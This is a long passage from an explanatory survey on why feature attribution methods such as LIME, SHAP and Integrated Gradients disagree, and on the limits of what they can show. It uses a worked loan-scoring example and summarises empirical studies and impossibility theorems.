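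They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of token pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With attention counted as a sixth method, the mean tau was 0.27 on single texts and 0.19 on pairs of texts. Among the five attribution methods alone, the mean was also 0.27, but it differed widely between models, at 0.43 for the BiLSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.11 means that two methods put about 56% of token pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance.

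Individual results vary even more. On one set of film reviews, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT had a tau of 0.87 for the BiLSTM and 0.05 for DistilBERT. The methods and the reviews were the same, so the difference must come from the models.

Tau probably overstates the disagreement, because it gives every pair of tokens equal weight. A few strongly positive or negative words usually determine whether a review is favourable, and Neely and colleagues point out that even people would be unsure how to rank the rest. Two methods could agree on the important words and still get a low tau because they rank the others differently.

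Disagreement is harder to justify between Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which both approximate Shapley values, yet their mean tau was only 0.28. Neely and colleagues conclude that the two are not interchangeable. If both use the same baseline, at least one of them must be a poor approximation for many inputs. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) also reports low correlations between attribution methods, especially for a transformer, and gives individual examples in which the average tau across methods was 0.01 and 0.05.

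### Six methods on four datasets

Krishna and colleagues widened the comparison to tables and images. Their six methods were LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many slightly noisy copies of the input. Their tabular datasets were COMPAS, with seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, and German Credit, with 20 features for each of 1,000 loan applicants. They also used news sentences and photographs. For methods that rely on random samples, they increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much, or used well over the recommended number, so sampling noise is unlikely to account for the results.

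On a neural network trained on COMPAS, most of the 15 pairs of methods (10 in the early preprint, 14 in the 2024 journal version) had negative rank correlations for "multiple" defendants. That could mean only a few of the 1,198 defendants in the test set, so the result shows that near-reversals happen but not that they are typical.

On news text, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1. Rank agreement is a strict measure, though. Krishna and colleagues computed it over the top 11 words, a quarter of an average sentence, and two random rankings of a 44-word sentence would score about 0.02. Most readers would call the rank correlations on the same sentences moderate. LIME's correlation with the other methods was between 0.4 and 0.6, and KernelSHAP's was between 0.2 and 0.4.

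The image results are the most extreme. LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when the features were regions of a photograph, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had one of 0.001 when the features were single pixels. Feature size may well matter, as Krishna and colleagues suggest, but the two results also come from different methods. LIME and KernelSHAP both switch regions on and off and fit a linear surrogate to the results, so they would probably agree better than most pairs whatever the feature size.

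Disagreement does not reliably increase with the number of features. Krishna and colleagues found less agreement on text than on tabular data, but they saw no drastic change overall when they added tabular datasets with up to 128 features, although LIME and KernelSHAP agreed less with the other methods on the largest dataset. Explanations of neural networks disagreed about as much as those of logistic regression, or more. On COMPAS, for every measure and every model to which they applied the gradient methods, the gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, but the methods in one pair did not agree with those in the other.

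In *Why Don't XAI Techniques Agree?*, Roy, Laberge and colleagues (2022) characterised disagreements between explanations of models that predict software defects.

### Newer measurements

Later work has not overturned these findings, though much of it measures something slightly different. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024), the closest successor, studies models that summarise text. On a dataset of news articles, attention and DeepLIFT ranked 75% of feature pairs in the same order and had a rank correlation of 0.64. LIME and attention ranked only 54% of pairs in the same order, barely better than chance.

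*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) mainly proves a theorem about correlated features, but it also reports an experiment comparing token rankings across ten copies of DistilBERT, each with a little random noise added to its weights. The mean rank correlation between copies was 0.637, and 88% of the neighbouring token pairs had a flip rate above 10%. With the much smaller weight changes that ordinary fine-tuning produces, that share was 14.5%. These results measure disagreement between models, not between methods. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) stresses that distinction and studies why models that make the same predictions can still receive different attributions.

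Language models can also explain their own decisions. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) examines these explanations when models decide whether two database records describe the same thing. For ChatGPT-5 and especially Llama-3.1, the features the models rated as important overlapped little with those they changed in their counterfactuals. Claude-4.6 was more consistent. As in the loan example, low overlap need not mean that either explanation is false.

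Researchers have also studied disagreement among training data attribution methods, which score training documents for their influence on an output. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares these methods by rank correlation and tests whether one method's scores can predict which of two documents another method will rank higher. The second test could detect shared information even when rank correlation is low.

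It is unclear how far the older figures apply to the largest models of 2026. Neely and colleagues found much lower agreement on DistilBERT, a transformer, than on a BiLSTM. That is not encouraging, but DistilBERT is tiny by current standards, and two models are too few to establish a trend.

### How people choose between explanations

In their second study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to 25 people, 13 from academia and 12 from industry, and asked how much the explanations in each pair agreed. Each participant saw five pairs, all from the COMPAS network, with the attributions drawn as bar charts. Participants said the two explanations mostly disagreed in 50% of responses, completely disagreed in 18%, and completely agreed in only 4%. Because the researchers picked the cases, these percentages do not show how often people would notice disagreement in ordinary work.

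Participants who saw some disagreement had to say which explanation they would rely on. In 38% of cases they answered "it depends". Otherwise they favoured KernelSHAP, more so in industry (80%) than in academia (60%). The most common reasons were that SHAP suits tabular data (36%) and that it was more familiar (25%). Of the reasons for choosing Integrated Gradients, 86% were that it had the better paper. Academics were more likely than industry participants to pick the explanation that matched their intuition (40% against 26%), which is risky if an explanation is meant to reveal that a model works in an unexpected way.

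Krishna and colleagues also asked how people resolve disagreements in their daily work. They report that 12 of the 14 respondents who had met the problem at work (86%) either used arbitrary heuristics or did not know what to do. Seven of the 12 had rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method or one with well-documented software, and five had no clear answer. The other two respondents would use a measure such as fidelity. That is more principled, but *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* finds that current faithfulness measures also disagree, at least for classification of tabular data.

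One participant who answered "it depends" wrote that the choice of method depends on whether one wants to compare a case with a baseline individual or to understand how the model behaves near that case. Much of the research on why feature attributions disagree reaches the same conclusion.

### Why even a linear model produces disagreement

The gradient and the Shapley values rank our applicant's three features in opposite orders, even though the loan score is a simple weighted sum. Model complexity therefore cannot be the only cause of disagreement.

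Part of the gap arises because the gradient is a rate and a Shapley value is an amount. This difference also explains the pattern Krishna and colleagues found among the gradient methods. SmoothGrad averages rates, so it resembles the gradient, while Integrated Gradients and gradient times input both produce amounts. All of their participants who compared the gradient with SmoothGrad saw at least some agreement, and all who compared the gradient with Integrated Gradients saw disagreement.

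The baseline accounts for the rest. In the notation of Koenen and Wright, a linear model's Shapley value is $\beta_i x_i - \beta_i \mathbb{E}[X_i]$, where $\beta_i$ is the coefficient, and the subtracted term is the same for everyone. Take a second applicant with an income of 6, savings of 2 and one year in the job:

| | Income | Savings | Years in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| First applicant, baseline of zero | 8 | 3 | 6 |
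| First applicant, average baseline | −2 | 0 | +4 |
| Second applicant, baseline of zero | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| Second applicant, average baseline | +2 | +3 | −1 |

Changing the baseline lowers the attribution for income by 10 points, for savings by 3 and for years by 2, whoever the applicant is. The two methods therefore agree exactly on how much more one applicant gets from a given feature than another. They disagree only when we rank the features within one application, because the three attributions have dropped by different amounts.

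Koenen and Wright found something similar on COMPAS. The methods again disagreed on measures that rank features within each case, but their scores for each feature across cases correlated highly, except for methods based on plain gradients. Koenen and Wright then trained networks on simulated data where each feature's true effect was known. When the inputs were standardised, which made zero the average, most methods that report amounts largely agreed. They conclude that different baselines are the main cause of disagreement.

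This is convincing for the experiments themselves, but their simulated features did not interact and were not correlated. Interactions and correlations can also cause disagreement, so the experiments could not show that baselines matter more than either.

Another of their simulations shows that the gradient is still useful for finding which features a model uses. Only ten of 20 features affected the outcome, and the task was to identify those ten. Methods based on plain gradients had failed to recover the size of individual effects, such as how many points a feature gave one applicant, but the gradient itself was nearly perfect at this task when effects were linear.

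Attribution methods can also disagree about a linear model when its features are correlated. The earlier Shapley calculation assumed that income and savings were independent. Suppose that among applicants, each extra £10,000 of income goes with an extra £5,000 of savings on average. Marginal masking ignores this link and gives the same values as before, while conditional masking takes it into account.

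Our applicant's income is one unit below average, so the expected savings fall from 1 to 0.5. If we learn the income first, the expected score therefore drops from 15 to 11.5, with 2 points lost directly and 1.5 through savings. Learning that savings are actually 1 then restores the 1.5. If we learn the savings first, the expected score doesn't change, because they are average, and learning the income then lowers it by 2. Averaging the two orders gives −2.75 for income and +0.75 for savings. The attribution for years in the job stays at +4.

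| Shapley values | Income | Savings | Years in job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal masking | −2 | 0 | +4 | 2 |
| Conditional masking | −2.75 | +0.75 | +4 | 2 |

Savings now count in the applicant's favour, because £10,000 is more than people on this income usually have. Both rows are correct. The marginal values describe how the formula treats the applicant's figures, and the conditional values also reflect how those figures are usually related. If a chart is labelled only "SHAP", a user may not know which of the two it shows.

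### Neighbourhoods, losses and interactions

A curved score allows methods to disagree for another reason, because its slope depends on where one looks. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight common methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, all do versions of the same thing. Each fits a simple model $g$ to the complex model $f$ in some neighbourhood of the input $x_0$:

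$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim Z} \; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

Here $\xi$ is random noise that turns $x_0$ into altered inputs, its distribution $Z$ defines the neighbourhood, and the loss $\ell$ penalises mismatch between $f$ and $g$. For these methods, $g$ is linear and its weights are the explanation. LIME and KernelSHAP differ in how heavily they weight each altered input. The gradient uses only inputs extremely close to the original, SmoothGrad uses a wider region around it, and Integrated Gradients uses the line from it back to the baseline.

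Suppose the lender stops giving points for savings above £20,000, so that savings contribute $3 \times \min(\text{savings}, 2)$ points. How many points is another £10,000 worth to an applicant who has £30,000?

| Method | Savings it considers | Average slope, in points per £10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Almost exactly £30,000 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | Around £30,000, with a standard deviation of £10,000 | 0.48 |
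| Integrated Gradients | Every amount from 0 to £30,000 | 2 |

At £30,000 the score is flat, so the gradient is zero. About 16% of SmoothGrad's noisy copies have savings below £20,000, where the slope is 3 points per £10,000, so the average slope is 0.48. Two thirds of the line used by Integrated Gradients lies below £20,000, so its average slope is 2, which the method multiplies by the savings of £30,000 to report 6 points. The three slopes differ because they are averages over different ranges of savings, and each is correct for its own range.

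The loss matters too, though less in this example. The gradient methods match slopes, whereas LIME and KernelSHAP minimise the squared gap between outputs. Fitting a straight line by least squares to savings spread evenly from 0 to £30,000 gives a slope of 2.22 instead of 2. Sometimes the loss makes no difference. Han and colleagues cite a proof that SmoothGrad converges to the same explanation as C-LIME, a variant of LIME that uses the same kind of noise as SmoothGrad but the squared-error loss.

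From this framework they derive what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Define the distance between the model and the class of simple models as the worst error of the best simple model:

$$d(f, G) = \min_{g \in G} \max_{x} \ell(f, g, 0, x)$$

The theorem guarantees that any explanation, however accurate in one neighbourhood, has a worst error of at least $d(f, G)$ in some other neighbourhood. In the capped savings example, with savings between 0 and £30,000, even the best straight line is off by one point somewhere, so $d$ is 1 if we measure error in points. The gradient's explanation is a flat line at 6 points, which is exact above £20,000 but 6 points too high for someone with no savings. Han and colleagues conclude that it is futile to look for the best explanation without first specifying a neighbourhood.

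The theorem guarantees that a bad neighbourhood exists, but that neighbourhood may contain only inputs nobody cares about. It also guarantees nothing when the model is linear, since $d$ is then zero, so it cannot explain the disagreement over the original loan score. For that score, all the methods can work from the same three coefficients, and they differ only in what they report about them.

Neural networks tend to produce more disagreement than logistic regression, partly because their scores are more curved. Methods that examine different neighbourhoods of an input then give different answers, even if each does its own calculation perfectly. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models make the true explanation harder to find, so different methods produce different false ones. That may also happen, but disagreement doesn't require it.

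The last reason attributions disagree is that methods handle interactions between features differently. Herbinger and colleagues prove that if two explanations use the same masking and differ only in their interaction rule, the gap between them consists entirely of interaction terms. The original loan score has no such terms, so the choice of rule makes no difference there.

It is hard to say how much each cause contributes in a real model, but some disagreement is error. The low correlation between Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, for example, is hard to attribute to the methods measuring different things. Sarpong and Commey point to another such fault, instability, in which one method with fixed settings produces different rankings on different runs.

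### Training a model so that its explanations agree

Some researchers have tried to remove disagreement at the source. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, train networks to be accurate and to have attributions that agree. In simplified form, the training minimises

$$L = (1 - \lambda) L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \big[ \mu D_{\text{rank}} + (1 - \mu) D_{\text{score}} \big]$$

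The first term penalises wrong predictions. $D_{\text{rank}}$ penalises low correlation between the feature ranks in two attributions, and $D_{\text{score}}$ does the same for their raw values. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight given to agreement, and $\mu$ divides that weight between the two kinds of correlation.

Schwarzschild and colleagues trained models on three tabular datasets to increase agreement between the gradient and Integrated Gradients. On the California housing dataset, this raised their pairwise rank agreement on new data from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, neither of which was used in training, also rose, from 56% to 79%. The models lost some accuracy (less than two percentage points on an electricity dataset) but were still more accurate than linear models.

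Consensus training might achieve agreement by making the explanations useless. To test this, Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features with no predictive value and counted how often one appeared among the five most important. For LIME on the electricity data, the rate fell from 11.8% without consensus training to 9.1% with it. For SmoothGrad on bank marketing data, it fell from 43.1% to below 1%. So the training did not make the explanations useless, and it improved some considerably.

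The trained models also became more nearly linear, but that does not explain the whole effect. When Schwarzschild and colleagues made networks more linear by penalising large weights instead, agreement hardly improved. In the loan example, the methods disagree even though the score is perfectly linear.

A more basic objection is that consensus training changes the model. If our lender wanted the gradient and gradient times input to rank the applicant's features in the same order, it would have to change the coefficients, because the applicant's values are fixed. Some people who had been refused loans would then get them, or the reverse. This may be acceptable while someone is still designing a model, but it doesn't help explain a decision that an existing model has already made. Schwarzschild and colleagues themselves say that consensus does not by itself make a model more interpretable.

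### Finding regions where methods agree

*GRANITE*, the method of Herbinger and colleagues, leaves the model alone and divides up the data. It works much like a decision tree:

1. Compute two explanations for all the cases and measure the disagreement between them.
2. Try many ways of splitting the cases in two, such as working days and other days, and recompute both explanations within each part.
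3. Keep the split that leaves the least disagreement, then repeat the process inside each part.
4. Stop at a set depth or when a part has too few cases, and undo any splits that achieved little.

Splitting the bicycle-hire data by working day showed why the overall effect of time of day was confusing. Hire peaks at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days, so a single average curve describes neither pattern. A single split typically left between 21% and 42% of the disagreement, depending on the model and the type of explanation.

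This improves understanding because each region comes with a description that a person can read. Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that if an effect changes gradually, the method may need many regions, and the result becomes hard to interpret. Memory use also grows with the square of the number of cases, so they worked with samples of 1,000.

Splitting also changes what the explanations describe, because each case is now compared with others in its region instead of with everyone. If we kept splitting until a region contained only our loan applicant, every feature would get an attribution of zero against the regional average, and the methods would agree perfectly but explain nothing. A reduction in disagreement is therefore most useful when the regions remain large. The algorithm also doesn't determine which baseline to use. The original loan score with independent features has no interactions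 or correlations for it to remove, yet the attributions against zero still differ from those against the average applicant.

### Showing the disagreement to the user

*XALIGN* displays disagreement instead of trying to reduce it. Its interface shows side-by-side heat maps from LIME, KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP for models made of decision trees). Squares on top of each map show how many of the model's decision rules involve a given range of a feature.

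One case study uses the German Credit dataset and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. All three attribution methods broadly agreed that long loans and large amounts indicated a bad credit risk, and the rules supported this. The three methods also agreed on the effect of a feature recording other instalment plans, but the rules indicated the opposite effect. Someone who compared only the attribution methods would have missed this disagreement.

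However, the conflict with the rules may not be serious. The size of a square reflects the number of rules, and a rule that applies to a handful of applicants counts as much as one that applies to hundreds. *XALIGN* therefore warns that a large square does not imply a large effect on the score. There is also no numerical measure of agreement, so users have to judge it by eye.

All three experts in the evaluation agreed that the tool would help them avoid trusting a model too much, and that they could identify which features drove a prediction. Only one agreed with the statement "I understand why the model made this prediction", and the other two were unsure. It seems that displays of this kind can make people suitably cautious, but that a user who sees two methods conflict still has to know what each one calculates.

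### Whether agreement is evidence of correctness

Close agreement does not prove that explanations are correct, and Neely and colleagues object to using agreement to judge methods at all. They point out that a single ranking may capture only a small part of a model's behaviour, so many different rankings may be equally faithful. Judging a method by its agreement with others would then penalise good explanations.

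This seems right as an objection to using agreement as a score, but it doesn't make agreement worthless. Its value depends on why the methods might have differed. Suppose two programs calculate the same Shapley values in different ways, with the same baseline and the same masking. If they agree, it is less likely that either has a bug or used too few samples. But they would still agree if the baseline were poorly chosen, so their agreement doesn't test the assumptions they share.

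The correlation of 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP on image regions is mostly evidence of this limited kind, because both methods switch off the same regions and fit the same type of surrogate. If blanking out part of a photograph produces an image unlike anything the model has seen, both explanations will be misleading.

If methods with different assumptions rank a feature first whatever the baseline, neighbourhood or masking, a user can report that the feature is important without defending any of those choices. *XALIGN* gives this as a reason to compare methods, but notes that agreement does not show that a model is correct, fair or causally valid.

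In the loan example's table of explanations, the gradient, gradient times input and the Shapley values agree only that years in the job has a positive sign. This is correct, but it counts in the applicant's favour, so it doesn't explain why the lender refused the loan, which is what the applicant wanted to know.

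## The ways a feature attribution can be wrong

When two attributions of the same loan refusal differ, both can be correct, because they often answer different questions. But attributions can also be wrong, and this happens in three ways:

- Sampling error: the program estimates a quantity and misses it.
- Surrogate misfit: the simple model behind the explanation fits the complex one badly.
- Mistaken inference: the number is exact, but it does not support the conclusion that someone draws from it.

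More computing time reduces sampling error, and checking how well a surrogate fits the model can expose a bad one. A mistaken inference from the attribution is harder to notice because the calculation itself is correct.

### Sampling error

Exact Shapley values usually take too much computation, so most programs estimate them from samples. Suppose the lender's software estimates average income from a random sample of past applicants, whose incomes have a standard deviation of £20,000, or 2 in the model's units. The attribution for our applicant's income is 2 × (4 − average income), so its standard error is 2 × 2/√n for a sample of n applicants. The exact attribution is −2. With 100 applicants, the standard error is 0.4. With four, it is 2, and about one time in six the estimate will be positive, wrongly indicating that the applicant's income counted in their favour.

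Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, objects that popular explanation software does not report standard errors for its attributions, as a statistician normally would. LIME and SHAP use unusual sampling and weighting schemes, so there is no easy formula for the error. Repeating the calculation on many resampled datasets would give an estimate of it, but would lose much of the speed that makes these methods attractive.

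### A surrogate that fits badly

The weights in a LIME explanation can depend heavily on the size of the region in which LIME fits its surrogate model. Watson reproduces an example from Wachter and colleagues in which the same feature gets a positive, negative or zero weight for the same prediction, depending on the size of that region.

A score of $x - x^3$ has a slope of +1 at $x = 0$, the point being explained. But a least-squares line fitted to inputs spread evenly from $-w$ to $w$ has a slope of $1 - 0.6w^2$.

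| Half-width of the region, w | Weight in the surrogate | Variation the line accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.85 | 99% |
| 1 | +0.4 | 70% |
| 1.29 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | −1.4 | 64% |

The last row is the most worrying because the fit may look good, with the line accounting for 64% of the variation, but the slope has the wrong sign at the input it is supposed to explain. A single goodness-of-fit figure is therefore not enough. Watson suggests checking how each weight and its standard error change as the region widens, and distrusting or abandoning the linear explanation if they change a lot.

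### Exact numbers and mistaken conclusions

Our applicant's Shapley value of 0 for savings does not mean that savings make no difference, but people do make this inference in practice. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's measure of patient survival.

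Interactions between features can cause the same mistake. American lenders must tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal, and researchers at Wells Fargo have proposed choosing these reasons by Shapley value. Shanklin and colleagues describe an applicant with four problems. A short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to a risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other features.

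| Problem | Shapley value | Fall in risk score if only this problem goes away |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of existing credit | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with room for two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. If the figure for credit use was a clerical error, the applicant would have no reason to check it, even though correcting it would help more than fixing either listed problem. Ranking by the last column does not always work. Shanklin and colleagues point out that if a penalty applies when either of two things is wrong, fixing only one of them changes nothing, so both get a zero.

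A reader can also draw a wrong conclusion by using an attribution about the model to answer a question about the world, or the reverse. Watson imagines a patient, Jack, whom a model unexpectedly diagnoses with a rare disease. Jack may want to know why the model made the diagnosis, or what in his body accounts for the disease. Watson argues that the long dispute between supporters of marginal and conditional attributions comes from this ambiguity, because marginal values suit questions about the model and conditional values suit questions about the world it describes.

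One model that Watson discusses predicted a low risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma. More of these patients survived because doctors sent them straight to intensive care and gave them extra attention, not because asthma protects against pneumonia. An attribution showing that asthma lowered the predicted risk would be correct about the model, but a hospital that used it to decide who could wait would put patients in danger. Conditional values would not prevent this, because asthma is correlated with survival in the data. Watson also asks for a causal model when the conclusions are about the world.

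### Explanations without error rates

Watson's other main complaint is that hardly anyone tests individual explanations. His standard comes from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who holds that passing a test supports a claim only if the claim would probably have failed the test if it were false. Such a test must be sensitive enough to detect real effects and specific enough not to report effects that are absent.

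Watson counts anchors among the few exceptions. Anyone with access to the model can check the claim "at least 95% of people who fit this rule are refused" by sampling such people. A feature attribution such as "Income: −2" is harder to test, because it isn't clear what the model would have to do for it to be false.

Tests with low sensitivity can do harm. Slack and colleagues built a deliberately racist classifier from data on reoffending, and it passed fairness audits that relied on LIME and SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues ask more generally how sensitive and specific a test can be if its only evidence is an attribution.

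### Completeness, linearity and a one-line example

Their answer covers every method with two properties. The first is completeness, which came up with Integrated Gradients. If the baseline contains many inputs, the attributions must add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over them:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j(f, \mu, x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\, f(X)$$

Here $\Phi_j$ is the attribution for feature $j$, and $\mu$ is the baseline.

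The second is linearity. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's attribution must be what the method would give if that feature's function were the whole model:

$$f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j) \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \Phi_j(f, \mu, x) = \Phi(f_j, \mu_j, x_j)$$

Linearity here is a property of the method, and the functions themselves can be nonlinear. Together, the two properties imply that the attribution for feature $j$ in a model of this form must be $f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E} f_j(X_j)$. For our applicant's income, this is 2 × 4 − 2 × 5 = −2.

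SHAP with marginal masking has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients under mild conditions on the model. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional masking but do not prove one. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME lack these properties, so the theorem does not apply to them.

A model with a single feature shows the problem. Let $f(x) = x^2 - x$, explain its output at $x = 1$, and let the baseline be $+\sqrt{0.6}$ or $-\sqrt{0.6}$ with equal probability. The output at 1 is 0. Over the baseline, $x^2$ is always 0.6 and $x$ averages 0, so the average output is 0.6. Any complete method therefore gives $x$ an attribution of 0 − 0.6 = −0.6.

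Raising $x$ from 1 to 1.1 raises the output from 0 to 0.11, although the negative attribution suggests that the output would fall. The slope, $2x - 1$, is +1 at this point. The attribution correctly indicates that the output is below the baseline average, but it does not show which way the output would move if $x$ changed.

This error is common within its family of models. Suppose the model is $ax^2 - x$ with the same baseline, and $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. The attribution is $0.4a - 1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$, so their signs differ whenever $a$ lies between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the signs differ at least a quarter of the time for a wider family, in which any higher power can replace the square.

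### The theorem

For sufficiently rich classes of models, the theorem shows that no rule can extract the right answer from the same numbers, even one cleverer than reading off the sign.

Take a question such as whether slightly more income would raise the score. The null hypothesis is that the model behaves in one way near the applicant, for instance that the score rises with income. The alternative is that it behaves in some other way, for instance that the score falls. Let $\mathcal{F}_0$ and $\mathcal{F}_1$ be the sets of models that fit each description. The user sees only the attribution and applies a rule $h$, which turns it into a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. The quality of the rule is then

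$$\text{Spec}(h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_0} \big[ 1 - h(\Phi(f, \mu, x)) \big], \qquad \text{Sens}(h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_1} h(\Phi(f, \mu, x))$$

Specificity is the chance of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the alternative is true. The infimum means that we judge the rule by the model on which it does worst. For any complete and linear method, and any rule whatever, the theorem states that

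$$\text{Spec}(h) \le 1 - \text{Sens}(h)$$

A user who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets a sensitivity and a specificity of ½ each. A user who always rejects the null hypothesis gets a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. Both strategies already reach the limit, a sum of 1, so no way of reading the attribution can guarantee better results than guessing.

The proof builds two models that behave differently near the applicant but receive the same attribution. We can do the same in the loan example by changing only the points a lender gives for income. The baseline is the average applicant, who earns £50,000, and straight lines connect the values in the table.

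| | £39,000 | £40,000 | £41,000 | £50,000 | Attribution for income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender A (the original) | 7.8 | 8 | 8.2 | 10 | −2 |
| Lender B | 8.2 | 8 | 7.8 | 10 | −2 |
| Lender C | 7.8 | 8 | 8.2 | 5 | +3 |

Our applicant earns £40,000 and scores 17 with all three lenders. Lenders A and B also produce the same complete attribution, (−2, 0, +4). But a pay rise of £1,000 adds 0.2 points with lender A and subtracts 0.2 points with lender B. No rule based on these numbers can distinguish the two lenders, because the numbers are identical for both. Lenders A and C respond identically to the pay rise, yet their attributions for income have opposite signs.

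The general argument has the same structure:

1. Choose any behaviour near the input and any number $\phi$.
2. Adjust the model away from the input until its average output over the baseline makes the attribution equal to $\phi$.
3. Do this once for the null hypothesis and once for the alternative, with the same $\phi$ both times.
4. The rule now rejects both models with the same probability, say $q$. Its specificity is therefore at most $1 - q$ and its sensitivity at most $q$, so the two cannot add up to more than 1.

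### What the theorem assumes

Step 2 only works if the baseline includes something outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. This condition is easy to meet. If the baseline is the training data, one sufficiently different example is enough, and a black image or a row of zeros is usually far from any real input.

The step also requires a class of models that includes the adjusted ones, which follow the chosen behaviour near the input and consist of a couple of straight pieces elsewhere. Common neural networks can represent such functions exactly. The theorem implies only that an applicant who knows just that the model is a neural network cannot rule out lender B, not that training would produce it.

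An applicant who knows that the score is linear can exclude both B and C. They can then divide the attribution by the distance from the baseline to get the right coefficient, −2/(4 − 5) = 2 points per £10,000. Our applicant can't recover the coefficient on savings this way, because their savings equal the average and so have an attribution of 0 whatever the coefficient is.

Very small changes are another exception, but only for some methods. The gradient for income is +2 with lender A and −2 with lender B, so it distinguishes them. Bilodeau and colleagues show that one can answer questions about sufficiently small changes perfectly with the gradient, but no better than by guessing with SHAP or Integrated Gradients. How small the change must be depends on the model. With lender B, the gradient correctly predicts that a £1,000 pay rise would lose points, but a rise to £50,000 would add two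 points.

The theorem's main limitation is that it concerns the worst case. A rule that works for nearly every model people train would still fail this standard if it failed on a single model. Whether attributions mislead in ordinary use therefore has to be tested by experiment.

### How attributions perform on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues used five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three sets of small images. For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and explained 20 test cases per network. To find the right answers, they changed one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the network's output.

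They first asked whether raising or lowering a feature would give the higher output on average, a question they call recourse. They then asked, about spurious features, whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. For recourse, they predicted that raising a feature would give the higher output if its attribution exceeded a threshold. For spurious features, their rule used the attribution's absolute value. They tried 40 thresholds and plotted the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity.

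SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method performed about as well as chance on images. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that a network trained on tabular data is often simple enough for its gradient at one point to indicate how its output changes nearby.

These results count against the usual way of reading attributions, but the rule the experiments used for recourse is also flawed. It would fail on our original loan score, where income gets −2 because the applicant earns less than average, although more income always helps. A reader who knew the baseline and accounted for whether the applicant was above or below it might do better. The same problem may explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline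 than with zero, which was the average after rescaling. No case lies below the minimum, so a positive attribution then means that raising the feature from the minimum to its present value increased the output. This objection applies only to the experiments, because the theorem covers every possible rule.

The image results probably also include some sampling error, because exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute for that many pixels and the software approximated them by blocking out groups of pixels.

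Attributions often seem to pick out features that matter to a trained model, but they seem much less dependable about the direction in which a feature should move. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes tests of whether changing the feature with the largest attribution moves the prediction more than changing the one with the smallest. On California housing data, it did in 94% of cases for both SHAP and LIME. On wine-quality data, it did in 74% of cases for SHAP and 80% for LIME. The full rankings also matched the measured effects far better than random attributions did, with correlations of 0.63 and 0.71 on the housing data and 0.29 and 0.31 on the wine data.

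### Later theory

More recent proofs support the general conclusion and clarify what would have to change. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines what a person could deduce from an explanation about a model's other predictions. It calls an explanation informative if it rules out some combination of decisions that the model might otherwise have made on a random sample of other cases. The paper assumes exact Shapley values, so there is no sampling error.

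SHAP is uninformative when the model could be a decision tree of any depth, but becomes informative when the tree must be shallow. Gradients are likewise uninformative for differentiable models in general, but informative when slope and curvature are limited. Counterfactual explanations need similar limits. Günther and colleagues conclude that explanations of single cases are too limited to support inferences about arbitrarily complex models, and that the algorithms are not at fault.

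They suggest supplying explanations together with facts about the model's robustness or simplicity. Suppose the lender certified that each feature earns points separately, and that the value of an extra £10,000 of income varies by at most one point across all incomes. The attribution of −2 means moving from £40,000 to £50,000 adds two points. The slope at £40,000 must then be between 1 and 3 points per £10,000, so the applicant can conclude that a small pay rise would help. Lender B could not honestly issue this certificate, because its slope changes from −2 to more than +2.

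Another response is to give up one of the two properties. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) rejects completeness as too restrictive, keeps linearity and builds attributions from very simple models. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not apply to a method that lacks one of the properties, but such a method may still fail to answer a given question. The theorem does not cover LIME either, and LIME still did no better than chance on images.

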